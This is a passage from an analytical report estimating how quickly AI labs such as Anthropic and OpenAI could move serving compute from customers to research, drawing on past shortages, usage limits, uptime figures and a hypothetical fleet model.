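Leaders who expected a decisive advantage might accept all these losses. Anthropic's investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion at the offering. If it gave up half its revenue for three months and a third of that business never returned, it would lose about $58 billion of revenue in total on the same assumptions as before, most of it over the next three years. If winning the race would double the company's value, the withdrawal would need to raise the chance of winning by about four percentage points to pay for itself. The true threshold could be lower, because lost revenue is larger than lost profit, or higher if investors panicked.

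The research gain would be modest, though. Serving customers takes between a quarter and a half of Anthropic's compute. If half of its revenue came from half of that capacity, moving those chips to research would increase research compute by 17% to 50%. Over three months, this equals about two to six extra weeks of computing at the old rate. That would matter a great deal if AI agents were about to start improving their successors very quickly, but much less if progress still depended on slow experiments or on ideas that extra chips do not produce.

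Anthropic could also try to rent the extra computing capacity. At the price in Google's deal with SpaceX, about $4.50 per H100 equivalent per hour, $8.5 billion would rent roughly 860,000 H100 equivalents for three months. If Anthropic's fleet has quadrupled since the end of 2025, as forecasts suggested, the withdrawal would free between 600,000 and 1.2 million. Renting would cost about as much as the immediate loss of sales, and customers would keep their service. Taking capacity from customers makes financial sense mainly when nobody has that many chips to rent, or when Anthropic cannot wait for delivery.

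## What have labs cut when compute ran short?

AI labs have run short of compute repeatedly since 2023, and have responded by capping usage, closing a product and turning away people who wanted to pay. No lab has announced that it took a large amount of capacity from customers for research, so these shortages are the best guide to whom a lab would cut first, how much warning it would give and how customers would react.

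### OpenAI closes Sora

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video generator. The Sora app launched in September 2025 and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora was also expensive to run, because each clip took minutes to generate and needed much more processing power than text or an image, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

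OpenAI restricted free users first. Near the end of 2025 it limited them to six videos a day, and the head of Sora, Bill Peebles, wrote, "Our GPUs are melting", according to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*.

OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the closing date for Sora's app and website, and 24 September for its API. OpenAI told developers about the September date on the day of the announcement, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI scales back Sora as it retires older video tools*. App users therefore had about a month to leave, while businesses that had built Sora into their own products had six months. Customers could spend leftover credits on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

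OpenAI also lost a deal with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands, and Disney responded with a friendly statement.

OpenAI said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs, CNN reported. It planned to use the computing for coding tools and enterprise customers, according to the news site The Decoder. A week earlier, Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, had told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to a CNBC report cited in Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

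Some of the computing capacity freed by withdrawing Sora may have gone to research. OpenAI said its "disciplined focus" on where it used compute would let it "innovate faster" as well as serve businesses better. The Sora research team also kept working, on simulations of the physical world for training robots. Sora is therefore the closest known case to a lab withdrawing a product to make room for research, but OpenAI has not said how it divided the freed chips between research and other uses.

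Sora used little of OpenAI's compute in any case. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026) puts its operating costs at about $1 million a day. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day, so Sora used roughly 0.7% of the budget. The share was probably higher in March, before much of the year's new capacity arrived. It's striking that OpenAI gave up a famous app and a Disney partnership for so few chips, though it might have closed a product with falling downloads anyway.

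### Anthropic's limits on subscribers

Anthropic has mostly dealt with shortages by limiting how much its subscribers can use. In summer 2025 it quietly introduced limits on Claude Code, its coding tool, which had at least seven partial or major outages in a month, according to TechBriefly (2025). On 28 July it announced weekly limits for its Pro and Max plans, to take effect a month later. Anthropic estimated in the announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), that the limits would affect less than 5% of subscribers. It said some people ran Claude Code day and night, and that one had used "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

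Anthropic expected the $20 Pro plan to provide 40 to 80 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model, and the $200 Max plan to provide 240 to 480, according to Neowin. Max subscribers were paying ten times as much for six times the hours, and later sued over the gap. If they reached the cap, they could buy more usage at API prices, so Anthropic still had capacity for them, but not at the flat rate. Many developers complained that Anthropic was punishing everyone for the behaviour of a few, VentureBeat reported.

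The next compute shortage came in spring 2026, and this time Anthropic gave subscribers much less warning. It first offered an incentive, doubling subscribers' five-hour allowances from 13 to 28 March outside the busiest weekday hours (5 to 11 am Pacific time), according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Before the promotion ended, Anthropic made allowances run out faster during those busy hours.

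According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Anthropic explained the change only after days of complaints, when an employee posted about it on X. The employee said about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. Pro subscribers would notice the change most, while only about 2% of those on the $200 plan would see a real difference. Weekly limits stayed the same.

Anthropic made other cuts around the same time. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that the company stopped some outside tools, including the AI agent OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions, and that it had lowered a default setting for how Claude thinks. In April it changed its pricing page for some users to show Claude Code as unavailable on the $20 plan. Fortune (2026) described the change as an apparent test. Anthropic has said it does not purposely degrade its models' performance.

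Lowering the default amount of thinking a model does may be the least visible way to save computing power. If Claude spends fewer tokens thinking about each question, Anthropic needs fewer chips, but customers still get an answer every time and availability figures don't change. Customers might notice worse answers, but they would struggle to prove the cause.

Peak-hour limits could also free chips for research without reducing what subscribers get over a week. The compute researcher Lennart Heim told Scientific American that inference rises sharply when people are awake, whereas training runs continuously. Suppose a service needs 100 chips in its busiest hours and 50 at other times. If the lab persuades enough people to work later that the peak falls to 80, researchers can use 20 chips all day that were previously free only in quiet hours. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this in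 March, and it could just as easily have used the spare capacity to keep its service running.

Anthropic later relaxed some of the limits. In August it announced a permanent 25% increase in weekly Claude Code limits from 14 September for its Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans (Saini, 2026, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*). By then it was renting SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. At least some of Anthropic's extra capacity therefore seems to have gone to customers, although more efficient models could also have made the increase possible.

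### OpenAI pauses sign-ups for its $200 plan

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, it gave the model only to a handful of enterprise customers while it prepared more computing capacity. After it released the model to subscribers, demand grew so fast that Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of product, warned on 9 September that the company might pause some subscriptions. The next day it paused sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT subscription, according to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

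The pause covered new sign-ups and upgrades to the $200 Pro plan, which gave 20 times as much usage as ChatGPT Plus. Sottiaux said this plan put the most strain on OpenAI's systems, and called the pause "the smallest step" that would keep access broad. Existing Pro subscribers kept their service. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI призупиняє підписки Pro через попит на Astra* that the API and the cheaper Go and Plus plans stayed open to new customers.

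OpenAI reopened the plan on 30 September at the same price but with a smaller allowance. *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that new subscribers got about half as much usage as before, measured at API prices. Existing subscribers could keep the old allowance until 29 October, then OpenAI moved them to the smaller one.

OpenAI attributed the lower allowance to "our increasingly efficient models" in *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* and did not mention a shortage. It had recently released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, at lower API prices. Half the allowance would cover the same number of tokens for a subscriber who moved to a model that cost half as much per token, but only half as many for one who stayed with a model whose price had not changed. OpenAI also dropped the five-hour limit, so subscribers could use their weekly allowance whenever they wanted.

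Constantin (2026) reports in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that OpenAI launched a $500 plan at the same time. The plan included a faster version of Astra. OpenAI later increased the Codex allowances on its $100 and $500 plans, according to an updated version of the same help page. OpenAI may therefore have used some of the capacity it saved on the $200 plan to serve other subscribers, including those who paid more.

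OpenAI had already paused sign-ups for the $20 Plus plan in November 2023, after a surge in usage. Its computing capacity grew more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025, but demand grew enough to cause another pause. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI also suspended new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because demand had nearly exhausted its capacity, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026).

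Pausing sign-ups, like Anthropic's ramp limits, slows the growth of demand but does not free chips that existing customers are using. That slower growth would let a lab give newly delivered machines to its researchers, but OpenAI said it was adding capacity to serve customers.

### Windsurf loses direct access to Claude

Anthropic's most severe known cut to a business customer was to Windsurf, which sells a coding tool built on several labs' models. In early June 2025, Anthropic removed nearly all the capacity for Claude 3 models that Windsurf bought directly from it. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full capacity, according to TechCrunch's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*.

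Anthropic first said it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", as quoted in *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*, a DeepLearning.AI news digest. A few days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company had cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, but also because computing was limited, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

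Windsurf ended direct access to the Claude 3 models for its free and trial users and offered a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, The American Bazaar reported. Windsurf quickly bought replacement Claude 3 capacity from other providers, but it still had no direct access to the new Claude 4 models, which rival coding tools had.

Windsurf's users could also connect their own Anthropic accounts to the tool. Anthropic would still have to process those users' requests, so the cut probably freed less computing capacity than Windsurf lost. This fits Kaplan's explanation that competition mattered more than computing capacity.

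The case shows how quickly a lab can cut off a business that is willing to pay. It shows less about firm promises of capacity, because it isn't public whether Windsurf had one. Windsurf does not appear to have sued.

### How often Claude was unavailable

Customers also lose service during outages. Anthropic (2026) reported on its status page that the Claude website was available 98.82% of the time over the 90 days to 10 June, equivalent to about 25 hours of complete downtime. The table compares those figures with the ones on the status page on 26 August.

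| Service | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 90 days to 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude website (claude.ai) | 98.82% (25 hours down) | 99.36% (14 hours down) |
| Claude Code | 99.02% (21 hours) | 99.38% (13 hours) |
| Claude API | 99.17% (18 hours) | 99.46% (12 hours) |
| Claude for Government | 99.92% (2 hours) | 100% (none) |

The API's availability was slightly lower earlier in the spring, at about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April, which Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls substandard for business technology. In March, every Claude service except the government one was available less than 99% of the time, according to the website AI Productivity.

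In all three 90-day periods, the API's uptime was below the 99.5% that Anthropic had targeted for its Priority Tier customers, though those customers may have had better service than the average. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* found about eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for the Claude website over the same 90 days.

These figures are weak evidence about shortages, because software faults also cause outages. The timing fits a shortage, since Claude was least reliable when Anthropic was tightening its limits and improved after Anthropic rented more machines. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) counted 54 incidents in July and 13 in September. But Anthropic may also have fixed bugs over the same months. Government customers had much less downtime than everyone else, perhaps because Anthropic kept more spare capacity for them, or because they sent fewer requests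 or received fewer software changes.

Incident counts can also make the service look worse than it was. Anthropic had at least one incident open for 52% of the hours in June, by Pingoru's count, even though its services were available about 99% of the time. An incident can stay open for days while affecting only a single model or a small share of requests.

### Which customers lost service first?

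The labs mostly cut capacity for users who paid a flat monthly fee or nothing. The table compares the main cases. If a lab did not say where the capacity went, the last column gives the most likely answer.

| Case | Notice | Who lost out | Who got the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Under 5 days | One business customer | Other business customers |
| Claude weekly limits, August 2025 | 31 days | Under 5% of subscribers | Probably other Claude users |
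| Claude peak-hour limits, March 2026 | None | About 7% of users | Probably other Claude users |
| Sora closure, from April 2026 | 33 days for the app, 184 for the API | All Sora users | Coding and enterprise customers, possibly research |
| ChatGPT Pro pause, September 2026 | 1 day | New $200 subscribers | Existing customers |
| Lower ChatGPT Pro allowance, October 2026 | About 30 days | Existing $200 subscribers | Possibly other subscribers |

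Labs have a financial reason to limit flat-rate plans first. Heim pointed out that a customer who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much, and a flat fee does not cover the difference. Customers who pay by the token pay more when they use more. In the cases above, OpenAI kept its API open while it turned away $200 subscribers, and Anthropic offered API prices to Max subscribers who had reached their cap.

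OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out a similar order on X after GPT-5 launched in August 2025. He said OpenAI would look after existing ChatGPT subscribers first, then API customers up to the capacity it had already allocated and promised them. After that, it would improve the free service and then take on new API demand.

No public report describes a lab deliberately cutting a customer's reserved throughput during any of these shortages. This is moderately good evidence that labs protect reserved capacity, since a customer who lost capacity they had paid for would have a strong reason to complain. But large companies often settle disputes privately, and confidentiality clauses could keep them quiet. If OpenAI or Anthropic has another serious shortage in 2027, there is perhaps a 90% chance that it will restrict free users or flat-rate subscribers before it deliberately cuts reserved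 capacity.

Customers who objected to these cuts have gained little. None appears to have recovered damages, and the lawsuit over Claude Max is still at an early stage.

The labs do not seem to have suffered much either. Anthropic's revenue grew very quickly in the first half of 2026 despite the limits and outages. Most labs were short of chips, so customers had few better alternatives. They might be less patient with a much larger cut, or with one that began when a rival had spare capacity.

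### Did researchers have to give up chips too?

In most of these cases, labs moved capacity between customers or products, and they blamed demand that had outgrown what they had. In *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, Albergotti (2026) reports that several frontier labs told him privately that they might have bought too little computing, either because demand had surged faster than they expected or because they had failed to secure enough power, chips or data centres.

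In at least one case, OpenAI moved capacity the other way, from research to products. When ChatGPT's new image generator became hugely popular in spring 2025, Altman said the company had to borrow computing capacity from research to keep up. This suggests that OpenAI can move chips between research and products at short notice, and that its leaders will slow research for a while when demand for a product surges.

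But a lab that limits its customers has usually decided not to move more chips from research to serving them. Heim cited reports that about 60% of labs' computing goes to research and development. At that share, moving a tenth of the research chips to customers would increase serving capacity by 15%, which might have prevented some of the limits in the table. Anthropic may have moved some chips in March 2026 before it limited subscribers. If so, it stopped while some customers were still short of capacity, presumably because it valued the remaining research more than those customers' extra usage.

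Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic rarely describe the choice this directly. Altman's 2025 list ranked groups of customers and left out research. In September 2026, Sottiaux said good service for existing users would always be the priority, but he was explaining why OpenAI had to turn away new subscribers, not comparing customers with research. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced the lower allowance for existing $200 subscribers. Google's Pichai has been much more open about putting research first.

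Outsiders might not be able to tell if a lab took computing capacity from customers for research. A Claude subscriber whose allowance ran out in 20 minutes in March 2026 would have had the same experience if Anthropic had moved chips from customers to its researchers. Labs' allocation records would settle the question, but labs don't publish them.

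## How fast could part of the capacity be withdrawn?

A lab could give its researchers some of its serving capacity within hours, and perhaps 30% within a week, without breaking any firm promise. It can cut service fastest to the customers it has promised least. Capacity under contract would take months to free, and the lab might never get the machines whose workloads cloud companies schedule.

The last column of the table shows which times come from contract terms or past cases and which are estimates.

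| When | Step | Promise it would break | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Give researchers chips that are idle in quiet periods | None | Past case, at a smaller company |
| Within hours | Delay batch jobs | None until the deadline passes | Estimate |
| Within hours | Tighten free use, or send more questions to smaller models | Usually none | Estimate |
| Within days | Lower subscribers' limits | None, unless the lab advertised a specific amount | Past case: Claude, March 2026 |
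| Within days | Lower developers' limits | None under Anthropic's standard terms | Past case: Windsurf, June 2025 |
| Within days | Stop new sign-ups | None | Past case: ChatGPT Pro, September 2026 |
| 30 to 60 days | End standard contracts or retire a model | None, with notice | Anthropic's terms and published policy |
| 1 to 12 months | Let reserved terms expire | None | Contract terms |
| Up to several years | Decline to renew negotiated contracts | None, with notice | Contract terms, mostly private |
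| Months, if ever | Take over cloud-operated capacity | Possibly the lab's agreement with the cloud company | Estimate |

A lab willing to break its promises could go faster. Its engineers could also reassign reserved capacity on the first day, and the lab could deal with the refunds and lawsuits later.

### How much serving capacity is idle?

Labs need enough chips for their busiest hours, so some are free at other times. *Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026), by two engineers at Runway, a company that makes AI video models, reports that Runway's requests peak at about 9 am US Eastern time and are lowest at about 8 pm, when they can be less than half the peak. If demand moved smoothly between its peak and half that level every day, an average of a quarter of the chips in a fleet sized for the peak would be idle.

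Runway lends those chips to its researchers overnight and takes them back before the morning peak. Moving a machine takes 20 to 60 minutes because Runway keeps customers and researchers on separate clusters. It does this partly so that a faulty research job can't take down the service customers use. On a shared cluster, the move would only be a scheduling decision, so a lab with the right software might do it in minutes.

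The evidence for Claude is less direct. *Claude's off-peak promotion is smart for servers, possibly bad for the grid* compares the busy hours in Anthropic's March 2026 promotion with general internet traffic and finds that they match well. The same article notes that the Chinese lab DeepSeek has cut its API prices by 50% to 75% for eight hours a day. Both labs therefore seem to have regular quiet hours, but have tried to fill at least some of them with customers' requests.

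Large operators may have few idle chips. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, estimated the hourly power use of 155,410 chips at the Chinese company Alibaba from a 185-day record. Nearly every chip had a job assigned to it, and power use varied by only about 6% within an average day. Low-priority work accounted for about a fifth of the power that jobs used.

Power is an imperfect measure of use, because a chip that holds a model ready for customers draws a lot of electricity even when few requests arrive. Alibaba's fleet also does training, which runs day and night. But the record is decent evidence that a large company with many kinds of work doesn't leave whole machines unassigned every night. OpenAI and Anthropic have been short of compute for years, so they have probably kept their machines assigned too. If a lab already lends its idle chips to researchers, those chips aren't extra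 capacity. Quiet hours would probably give either lab only a few per cent of its serving capacity.

Rarely used models may waste more capacity. *ModelLess* (2026), a paper about sharing chips between such models, replayed a normal week of requests and released a model's chips whenever no request had arrived for 60 seconds. This freed almost 48% of the chips' time. Most of that time came in stretches of more than an hour, but half of the stretches lasted about a minute or less. The average chip had to return to its original model about 99 times a day.

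Only some research can survive such interruptions. *Recycling the World Computer* (Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin), a slide deck from the cloud company Modal, recommends work that splits into many independent pieces and can easily restart. Testing a new model on thousands of problems would fit, but a training run that needs its chips to exchange data constantly would not. Runway also keeps a permanent set of research machines that it never hands to customers.

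*Valve* (2026), a paper about running urgent and non-urgent requests on the same chips, explains that operators keep some chips idle so that sudden bursts of requests don't slow the service. According to Dorsey and Kafonek, the average wait grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of time that the chips are busy. If a lab took ten of 100 chips that were busy 85% of the time, the other 90 would be busy 94% of the time, and customers would wait about 2.7 times as long on average.

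Large fleets of chips can safely run fuller than small ones, because random bursts matter less when there are more requests. Runway's engineers put safe utilization at about 70% for four chips and above 95% for 400. The largest labs therefore need proportionally less spare capacity for bursts, so they can withdraw a smaller share of their chips from that reserve.

### What could a lab do in the first week?

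A batch job is a set of requests that the customer doesn't need answered immediately, such as sorting a million old documents by topic. *Valve* notes that these jobs often come with a promise about total volume only, or with no promise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold batch processing at half price, with up to 24 hours to finish.

Delaying batch jobs frees chips only once. If a lab postpones every job by a day, its researchers can use those chips for one day. The next day the lab must start the postponed jobs, which need as many chips as before. To keep the chips, it must stop accepting some batch jobs, and some customers will then send the same requests through the ordinary service.

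A lab can also answer the same questions with less computing. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that ChatGPT's Auto mode selects a model for each question based on its difficulty. OpenAI could send more questions to smaller models within hours by changing that rule. Developers who specify a model in their requests would be unaffected, so the saving would come from people who use the chat apps.

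These quick steps mostly affect free users and subscribers. Lowering developers' limits is just as easy technically, but it costs the lab much more revenue, because developers pay by the token.

### How much would research gain?

Suppose a share *s* of the compute that a lab controls serves customers, and the rest, 1 − *s*, goes to research. If the lab withdraws a fraction *f* of the serving part, research gains *f* × *s*. Its compute therefore grows by this factor:

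1 + *f* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

| Share serving customers (*s*) | Withdraw 10% | Withdraw 25% | Withdraw 50% | Withdraw all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| 0.40 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

The result depends heavily on *s*. A lab that mainly serves customers could more than double its research compute by taking the chips that serve them, but it would gain little if it already used most of its chips for research.

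Anthropic seems to be nearer the top of the table. Epoch AI puts its inference costs in 2025 at $2.7 billion and its research compute at $4.1 billion, which makes *s* about 0.40. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports an estimate of less than a third for the first half of 2026.

Both figures are probably a little too high for this formula, because they include machines that cloud companies schedule. Suppose Anthropic uses 40 of every 100 units of compute for customers, and cloud companies schedule ten of those 40. Anthropic then controls 90 units, 30 of which serve customers, so *s* is 0.33. If it withdrew half of those 30, research compute would grow by a factor of 1.25, compared with 1.33 at *s* = 0.40.

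### A hypothetical fleet of 100 units

The next example follows one imaginary lab for 90 days. It schedules 100 units of compute, of which 60 go to research and 40 serve customers. Apart from that starting split, which is close to Anthropic's in 2025, the numbers are invented to show how the steps add up. The assumptions are:

- The fleet doesn't grow. A cloud company runs the lab's model on another ten units, and the lab gets none of them.
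- Every number is an average over the whole day, after the lab's usual overnight lending to researchers.
- The lab delays all batch jobs on the first day and then stops accepting them. A third of that work comes back as ordinary requests.
- It halves free use on the first day. Within a week it cuts subscribers' use by 30% and developers' use by about a fifth.
- By day 90 it has retired its least-used models, which frees one unit.
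- Contracts that cover three units end by day 90 and the lab doesn't renew them. A third of that work also comes back.

| Use of the serving capacity | Units at the start | Freed by day 1 | Freed by day 7 | Freed by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time that researchers don't already use | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Batch jobs | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Free users | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Subscribers | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
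| Pay-as-you-go developers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Keeping rarely used models ready | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reserved and negotiated contracts | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** | **8** | **12** | **15** |
| **Research compute** | **60** | **68** | **72** | **75** |

Research compute reaches 1.13 times its original level on the first day, 1.20 times by the end of the week and 1.25 times by day 90. The lab gets 12 of the 15 units in the first week, so contracts and notice periods mainly limit the size of this withdrawal and do little to slow it. If the lab ignored every promise, it could take all 40 units at once, and research compute would grow by a factor of 1.67.

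Over the 90 days, the researchers would get about as much extra computing as they previously used in three weeks.

The most doubtful assumption is that contracts cover only seven of the 40 units. Anthropic's small backlog of contracted revenue suggests that contracts cover a small share of its capacity, but other labs may have committed more of theirs. If contracts covered 20 units and the other uses shrank in proportion, the lab would free about seven units in the first week instead of 12.

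The example also leaves out how customers would react. Some free users would buy a subscription when they reached the new limit, and the lab would have to serve them. Others would leave, which would release more chips but reduce the lab's future sales.

### Giving customers none of the new chips

A growing lab could avoid most of these cuts by keeping its new capacity for research. Suppose the same fleet doubles to 200 units in a year. If the split between customers and research stayed the same, customers would get 80 units and research 120. If the lab instead kept 40 units for customers, research would get 160, a third more, and no customer would lose existing service.

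This is slower at first. With steady growth, research would have 79 units after three months, compared with 71 if shares stayed constant. The extra capacity would exceed the 15 units freed in the earlier example after about five and a half months.

A faster-growing lab would reach that point sooner. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending triples each year. If the imaginary fleet quadrupled in a year, the extra research capacity would pass 15 units in under three months. By the end of the year, research would have 360 units, compared with 240 if its share of the fleet stayed constant. But real fleets have probably grown more slowly than spending.

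Customers might still get more service from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of compute could therefore run about 77% more agent work. At that rate, 40 units could do what 71 did a year earlier. Some of the improvement presumably came from newer chips that are better suited to inference, so a lab that kept all its new chips for research would improve less.

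A lab could also do this in part. If customers' share fell from 40% to 30% while the fleet doubled, serving would still grow from 40 units to 60, and research would reach 140. Customers would see their service expand and might never realise it could have expanded more. Google, which gives DeepMind first claim on capacity, may already be doing something similar.

### What could make this fail?

The plan depends on chips arriving on time. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst distinguishes contracted capacity from capacity that is online with power and permits. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts work between six weeks and six months after Nvidia sells it. If the imaginary fleet grew by only half, research would reach 110 units instead of 160.

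Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic's SpaceX agreements could end before the capacity meant to replace them arrives. If the imaginary lab lost 25 units this way and kept all 40 serving units running, its researchers would drop from 60 units to 35. It would then have to cut customers' capacity or accept slower research.

If some contracts promise customers more capacity over time, withholding new capacity could become a large cut for customers without contracts. Suppose the customers with contracts start with seven units and have a right to triple that, or 21 units, by the end of the year. If the lab still held the total at 40, everyone else would have to share 19 units instead of 33.

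Even customers with no such right expect to grow. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. PitchBook's estimate in June was 140%. Customers won't keep growing that fast, but many have probably planned for much more than 77% a year.

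A May 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A lab that kept its serving capacity constant would soon have to ration it or raise prices. Heim thinks labs prefer usage limits to price rises, so existing customers would probably reach their limits more often even though the limits hadn't changed.

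Money is probably the biggest obstacle for a lab that rents its chips. Compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). If the compute bill doubled and sales stayed flat, compute would cost 116% of revenue, before salaries and other expenses. If the bill doubled but Anthropic also sold 77% more tokens at the same price, the figure would be about 66%. Anthropic could sustain that for a while, but competition has been pushing prices down.

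Withholding new capacity therefore works best for six months to a year, while the lab's savings last and before customers outgrow their existing capacity. It also suits Google much better than OpenAI, which must triple its sales in 2027 to meet its forecast.

### Would anyone notice?

Customers would notice some of these steps within hours and would not notice others at all. The delays in the table are estimates, based on past cases where they exist.

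| Step | First sign outside the lab | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Using idle time, or delaying batch jobs within their deadline | None | None |
| Using smaller models or less thinking | Worse answers | Days to weeks, and hard to prove |
| Lowering limits | Users run out sooner | Hours to days |
| Stopping sign-ups or retiring models | The lab's own announcement | Immediate |
| Declining renewals | Complaints from the customers affected | Weeks, and they may stay private |
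| Withholding new capacity | Sales grow more slowly than compute spending | Months |

When Claude's limits tightened in March 2026, subscribers quickly posted screenshots on Reddit, GitHub and X, but they could not tell where the chips had gone. A lab could hide a withdrawal by calling it a shortage, and most customers would believe it because labs really are short of compute.

Quarterly accounts would provide better evidence, but they would come much later and be hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell in the third quarter largely because the company paid more for short-term capacity, and late deliveries or weak demand could also lower that ratio.

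Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), the estimates covered 13 to 20 July, and Anthropic released them about two months later, on 17 September. A snapshot of a single week could easily miss a temporary withdrawal of capacity from customers.

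Outsiders could not detect a withdrawal from the reported percentages. Safety work took about 6% of research compute, and research done by AI took about 12%. If Anthropic gave its researchers a quarter more chips and kept the same mix of projects, both percentages would stay the same. To detect a withdrawal, outsiders would need to know how compute is split between customers and research, or the total amount of research compute, at least once a month.

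Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators work inside the company, with access to internal systems and data, and monitor measurements like these. They could probably spot a large change within days if they had live allocation records. Whether the public would find out depends on what Anthropic lets them publish. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), so it would be awkward to refuse them information about it.

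Labs could make the split harder to check by arguing that it no longer means much. Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, said "Let’s stop talking about training versus inference" and described the company's models as being in more or less constant training (Muppidi, *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips*). He has a point, but a lab can still record whether each job is for a customer or its own staff.

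According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. Extra research compute would be especially valuable to a lab at that point, so outsiders may soon have more reason to ask how fast a lab could withdraw capacity from its customers.

If OpenAI or Anthropic quietly moved 15% of its chips from customers to research by lowering usage limits, there is perhaps a 90% chance that customers would complain publicly within a week. There is only about a 30% chance that outsiders could establish within three months where the chips had gone. They would most likely find out through a leak, because researchers would notice that they suddenly had more chips, and some would probably talk.
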